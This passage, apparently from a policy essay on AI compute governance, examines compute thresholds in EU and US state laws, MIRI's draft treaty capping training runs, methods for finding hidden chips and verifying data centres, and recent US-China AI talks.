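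Other regulators have more freedom. The European Commission has to adjust its threshold when technology changes, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes that the Commission can do so through a delegated act, without full approval by the European Parliament. New York's financial regulator can make rules under the RAISE Act. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature, starting with a report due by 1 January 2027. It must keep the definition focused on the frontier, which probably means raising the threshold. In SB 53, the legislature acknowledged that models behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks, but left those models to future legislation.

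Indexing the threshold to the largest training run would avoid repeated decisions and keep the number of newly covered models near 15 a year, but regulators would need to know the size of that run. If the largest run is Grok 4's, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a threshold one order of magnitude lower is 5 × 10²⁵. If a rival has secretly trained a model with 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the threshold should be 2 × 10²⁶, and models between the two thresholds are covered by mistake. A developer might also start training a model above the threshold and finish below it because a competitor had released a larger one. Regulators could address this by fixing the threshold for a year at a time, but they would still need to know the size of the largest run.

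### Testing models or regulating companies

Capability tests measure danger more directly than compute does, and they don't become outdated just because training gets cheaper. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* argues against using them as the main threshold because no set of tests can cover every risk from an advanced model. The most informative tests also can't be run until the model exists and could be stolen, whereas a developer can estimate the compute for a training run before it starts.

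Most writers Ansari reviews therefore want to keep compute as a first filter and add capability tests and monitoring after release. The EU's system already comes close to this, because a developer can contest the presumption above 10²⁵ FLOP and the Commission can designate a model below it. This handles the threshold's erosion better than a fixed figure alone, but it works only if regulators notice the smaller models that deserve attention. A scientific panel can alert the Commission to them, but neither can test every model trained with 10²³ FLOP.

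Lawmakers could also regulate companies by their size or spending instead of assessing each model. This suits an industry in which final training runs are a small part of development costs. A company that spends billions on AI research is likely to produce dangerous capabilities first, whether its best model took 5 × 10²⁵ or 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

New York has moved partway towards this. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the state replaced its compute-based definition of a large developer with the $500 million revenue test. But in both states, a company still has to train, or start training, a model above 10²⁶ operations before its revenue matters. A rich company whose efficient models stay below that figure has no duties under either law. The revenue test therefore reduces the number of developers with the full set of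 duties but doesn't prevent erosion of the compute threshold. To prevent that, lawmakers would have to cover any company that meets either the revenue test or the compute threshold.

Revenue can also be a poor measure of a company's ability to build advanced AI, since a well-funded start-up may sell nothing for years. The FRONTIER Act considers spending too, but it would count a developer as "large" only if it had both over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years. A developer that spent $5 billion before earning any revenue would still escape the duties for large companies. Spending alone would be a better test, though companies could argue about which costs count as AI development.

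A company test of this kind would not cover a small group that reproduces a dangerous capability years later or downloads a model that has it. Pilz and colleagues instead want governments to use the time before a capability spreads. Large developers would test for dangers and share their findings, and their stronger models could help build defences, for example by finding software vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them. In biology, though, even a very capable model might not find a cure for a toxic agent that a weaker one helped design. For capabilities that are hard to defend against, they think governments should prepare early to restrict the spread.

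## Could rules on compute hold across many countries?

A legal limit on training slows the frontier only if developers in other countries can't continue or agree not to. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) roughly estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China also stopped but everyone else continued, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. The six-month estimate is consistent with mid-2026 assessments, cited by Prabhakar and colleagues, that leading Chinese systems were three to eight months behind the strongest closed American models.

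The length of such delays depends on how fast the follower's effective compute grows. Cutting off a country's chips delays it only until better methods make up the difference. If the leaders' effective compute stopped growing and software efficiency still tripled every year, a developer with a tenth as much would catch up in about two years without any new chips.

Even if a government would accept a limit on compute that its rivals also accepted, it has little reason to go first. It would give up its lead without making anyone safer for long, and it couldn't easily tell whether the others had stopped.

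### How governments could lose the option

In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) asks whether governments could still restrain AI development if they later decided it was too dangerous. He assumes they would ban training above some amount of compute, move all large clusters into monitored data centres, track new chips, and restrict research that weakens the limit.

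Like Sastry and colleagues, Barnett focuses on training because a finished model is much harder to contain. The weights of the largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Nobody knows how a government could prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy.

He describes 15 developments that could make restraint harder and judges how reversible each is. Five are almost impossible to reverse: algorithmic progress, new approaches to AI that need less training compute, and the creation, release or autonomous spread of a dangerous model. He considers the spread of hardware difficult to reverse, but a government could in principle find the chips and collect them. Political obstacles, such as company lobbying or a refusal to accept inspections, are easier to reverse.

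Algorithmic progress forces down the legal limit on compute, and may eventually let developers train a dangerous model on a cluster too small for anyone to monitor.

The spread of hardware makes this problem worse, and the number of chips outside the United States matters more than their share of the world total. About 28% of the world's AI compute, or some 5.6 million H100-equivalents, is outside the country. If the world total grew tenfold and that share stayed the same, the amount would rise to 56 million.

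Barnett's plan lets people keep using existing models because he assumes that none of them is catastrophically dangerous. That assumption already looks doubtful, because his definition of "catastrophically dangerous" includes models that can substantially help to develop more dangerous ones. METR estimates that AI alone makes progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times faster, which suggests that the best models are at least getting close to meeting this definition. If they already meet it, governments would also have to monitor who runs them, which Barnett thinks may be prohibitively difficult.

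He also admits that nobody can identify a point of no return in advance, and concludes that governments should act early. That reasoning would support acting early at almost any date, so its strength depends on how burdensome the early measures are. Tracking chips and requiring developers to report capabilities probably impose fairly little burden. He also recommends selling fewer chips directly to small buyers and offering them cloud access instead, which would burden countries that want their own hardware.

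### A treaty that caps training

MIRI has also drafted the kind of treaty that Barnett has in mind. Aaron Scher, who made the high estimates of catch-up progress, is a lead author of the draft. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and any further training of existing models that uses more than 10²³ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and can use only methods on an approved list. Grok 4 took about 500 times as much compute as the 10²⁴ FLOP limit allows, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 took about four times as much. The halt could last for decades.

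Owners would have to keep any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a monitored data centre. At 40% of peak speed, 16 H100s would take five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so the cluster limit supports the ban quite well. But they would take only 18 days to perform 10²². Between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, the approval rule would depend heavily on honest reporting, informants and intelligence work.

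The draft's most controversial part is its restriction on research. Scher and colleagues argue that a cap on compute can't last without it. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the largest unmonitored cluster has to shrink just as fast:

| Years after the treaty starts | Largest unmonitored cluster (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 16 |
| 1 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 0.6 |

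After three years, governments would need to monitor anyone with a single H100, and eventually they would have to monitor ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues consider that morally undesirable even if it were possible. They also worry that a single discovery could make efficiency jump with little warning. They say the transformer alone was worth about two years of progress.

The argument is sound if efficiency keeps rising at that rate, but a cap on training would probably slow the rise. Some of the largest past gains, such as the transformer's, were bigger in larger training runs, which the cap would rule out. Researchers would also have fewer chips for testing new ideas. Gains from better data and from distilling existing models would probably slow least, because these methods work well at small scale.

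This makes it hard to keep the research restrictions narrow. The draft's definition of frontier methods covers algorithms but also data selection and data generation, which a large industry works on. Scher and colleagues believe that only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to the restricted research, few enough for inspectors to interview. That estimate may be right for people who design new training methods, but it seems low if it includes everyone who knows how to prepare good data. Interviews would also be much less useful once AI systems can do the research themselves.

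An Executive Council would run the treaty, initially with only the United States and China as members. It would decide by consensus, and each member could veto decisions by the treaty's technical body. The head of that body could lower a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it. If a sudden gain in efficiency helped one of them, that government could block the lower threshold that the treaty needed.

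Critics can reasonably object that this gives two governments enormous power over everyone else's computing and new reasons to watch researchers. Scher and colleagues concede that such powers are open to abuse, but reply that the current path is worse, because a superintelligence built by a private company could leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology. This is a good reply if the only alternative is an uncontrolled race, but less convincing if ordinary regulation of the largest developers would prevent such an outcome. The draft also relies on the two governments to end the halt when it is no longer needed. If ending it requires consensus, as their other decisions do, either government could keep everyone else's limits in place indefinitely.

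### Finding hidden chips

Governments would have to ensure that known data centres stay within the limit, that new chips go only to known data centres, and that nobody has a large hidden stock of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared how eight proposals for international agreements would handle these tasks. They expect the search for hidden data centres to fail first as the compute needed for dangerous capabilities falls.

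A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that stands out on a building of its size, so satellite images usually reveal it. In the one study that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container.

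The table also shows how long each site would take to perform 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations at 40% of peak speed. MIRI's limit is 10²⁴ operations, while two of the other proposals, by Anthony Aguirre and by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, set the limit at 10²⁷.

| Hidden H100s | How visible the site is | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Difficult to conceal | 7 hours | 10 months |
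| 10,000 | Usually visible to satellites unless concealed | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | Resembles an ordinary commercial building | 1 month | 80 years |
| 100 | Fits in a shipping container | 10 months | 800 years |

A limit of 10²⁷ FLOP is much easier to verify than MIRI's, because only a very large site could break it within a year, though it would ban almost nothing that developers have done so far. MIRI's limit would stop far more, but inspectors would have to account for nearly every chip.

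This choice gradually disappears as efficiency rises. If software efficiency triples every year, then after about two years a project needs only a tenth as many chips to reach the same capability in the same time. That moves it down one row of the table, from a site that is hard to hide to one that satellites can barely find. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, the same move takes one year.

People who think compute rules are becoming obsolete can point to this calculation, and to models that gain ability from inference compute, which a training limit doesn't count. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that early reasoning models were a bad sign for their plan. But the argument is strongest against a fixed ban that has to keep a known capability from everyone for decades. It is weaker against an agreement that lasts a few years and covers the most advanced models, because these still need very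 large sites.

Paper records can narrow the search. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents to the companies that own them, but has located sites holding only about 15% of the world total. Koopmanschap and Barten think most of the remaining owners are traceable too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. These are probably scattered among many owners, so a million is a loose upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

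### Checking known data centres

Several methods exist for checking chips whose location is known, but few are ready for use between rivals who expect each other to cheat. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as usable now, and the usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspections. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) covers checks the United States could use on exported chips, and recommends using export controls to test methods for later treaties. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that taps a cluster's network connections and records the traffic so that both sides can check it later.

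| Method | What it can show | What it would miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry of new chips | Where each chip went after it left the factory | Chips already sold | Feasible while there are few suppliers |
| On-site inspection | What hardware a declared site contains | Undeclared sites, changes between visits | Usable now, but needs many inspectors |
| Remote video inspection | Whether chips are where the owner claims | What the chips are doing | Relatively established |
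| Short-notice request to return a chip | Whether the owner still has it | What the chips are doing | New to export controls |
| Features built into chips | Location, and perhaps the type of work | Older chips, successful tampering | Not yet robust against states |
| Network taps | Traffic in and out of a cluster | Clusters without a tap | Schematic design |

The hardest task is to tell permitted work from banned training without exposing a company's secrets. The most demanding audits, meant to detect active deception, aren't yet feasible. If other methods fail, governments could switch off the chips and let rivals confirm that the chips have no power. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this reliable, but a shutdown would end the economic benefits that make a treaty acceptable.

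Barnett takes some encouragement from the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. AI is harder to inspect, partly because inspectors can't count copies of a model the way they count missiles. Governments may also refuse to open military data centres. The United States and China would each have to be convinced that the other was enforcing the rules at home, a problem that Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis leaves out.

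### Chip suppliers and voluntary pacing

A smaller group of governments could begin with new chips. The supply chain depends on ASML in the Netherlands, TSMC in Taiwan, and three makers of high-bandwidth memory, two South Korean and one American. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States could therefore register nearly all new advanced AI chips and refuse to supply buyers who reject inspections.

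Such a club could gain influence quickly. The world's AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, so conditions on that year's new chips would have covered about two-thirds of the stock by the end of the year. But Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on how many unmonitored chips remain, however small their share of the total. The club would also miss Huawei's chips, a small but growing supply. If China weren't a member, it would probably see the club as another set of American export controls, and its developers would have less compute but no reason to stop.

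Developers could also agree among themselves to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, coordinate the pace of progress and support global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first of these, and Sam Altman promised OpenAI would match it, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026).

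The companies could start immediately, and evaluators inside them could see unreleased models and research methods that counting chips would not reveal. METR's work at Anthropic shows that such access can produce useful estimates of the pace of progress, but also that it has limits, since Anthropic redacted part of the analysis. A voluntary agreement would not cover developers that stayed out, and each member would be tempted to leave if an outsider got ahead. So far the commitments concern access for evaluators, and nobody has agreed on a speed limit.

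### What the United States and China have agreed

In September 2026 the U.S. and Chinese governments agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost identical, except that the White House refers to "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, and China refers to AI.

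The incident channel needs a lot of work before it can be useful. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree which ones to pass on. California's reporting duty is a state law, so the federal government would need its own system or access to the state's reports. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most US-China relations allow.

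Before the leaders met again in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would cover ways of testing advanced models, human control and warnings about serious incidents. The talks included no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the Chinese account, Xi called for closer coordination on safety risks and for AI to stay under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports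 a broader agreement on "minimum guardrails", but it is a weak source and its summary doesn't define the term. Neither side's account makes clear whether officials also held the technical exchange promised for November.

Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department announced its new restrictions on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the main unresolved disputes. So although chip controls might help verify an agreement, they are also one of the main obstacles to negotiating it.

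MIRI's staged plan also begins with confidence-building and transparency, so the dialogue could be a first step towards something stronger. Barnett suggests that governments share the locations of their major data centres and information about their most capable unreleased models. Neither government has announced that it will do so.

The US government has preferred voluntary commitments at home. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord concerns how companies supervise themselves and has no legal force, so it gives China little assurance about what American developers will do.

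### Countries without a frontier developer

Most governments have no frontier developer to regulate. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, examined the rules of twenty such "middle powers", including the EU. They looked for duties to assess risks, evaluate models and report incidents, and for bans on dangerous uses or capabilities. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of these four areas, but only 22% of all provisions were in binding law. No jurisdiction outside the EU imposed a binding duty on developers to have their models evaluated.

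Schwab and colleagues summarise the analyst Anton Leicht's argument that these countries can do little to constrain frontier development and should concentrate on how people use AI within their borders. Others disagree about how far European rules can spread. Rules that require only paperwork may change little elsewhere, because a developer can sell the same model everywhere and write the extra documents only for Europe. But if a rule requires changes to the model itself, the developer may find it cheaper to make them for all its customers.

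Some middle powers have more influence through hardware than through AI law. South Korea supplies memory chips, the Netherlands licenses exports of lithography machines, and Malaysia can let inspectors into data centres that American companies run there. An agreement on compute would need their cooperation even if the United States and China negotiated it.

Other countries' interests may differ from those of the two leading countries. Schwab and colleagues note that many governments see access to computing power, skills and models in their own languages as more urgent than reducing risks. Under MIRI's draft, countries that don't join would lose access to AI chips, and those that do would place their larger clusters under a council where they have no seat. Barnett's preference for cloud access over chip sales would also leave smaller countries dependent on foreign providers. Chinasa Okolo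 and Mubarak Raji, cited by Schwab and colleagues, argue that international AI governance already neglects the priorities of poorer countries. For example, no African country helped negotiate the Council of Europe's AI treaty.

MIRI's draft agreement offers members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly offers peaceful nuclear technology to countries that give up weapons, and 191 parties have joined it. Even so, India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons outside the treaty, and North Korea left it and built them too. Scher and colleagues believe that a single such failure would be intolerable with superintelligence, so their agreement would have to work much better than the treaty they use as a model.
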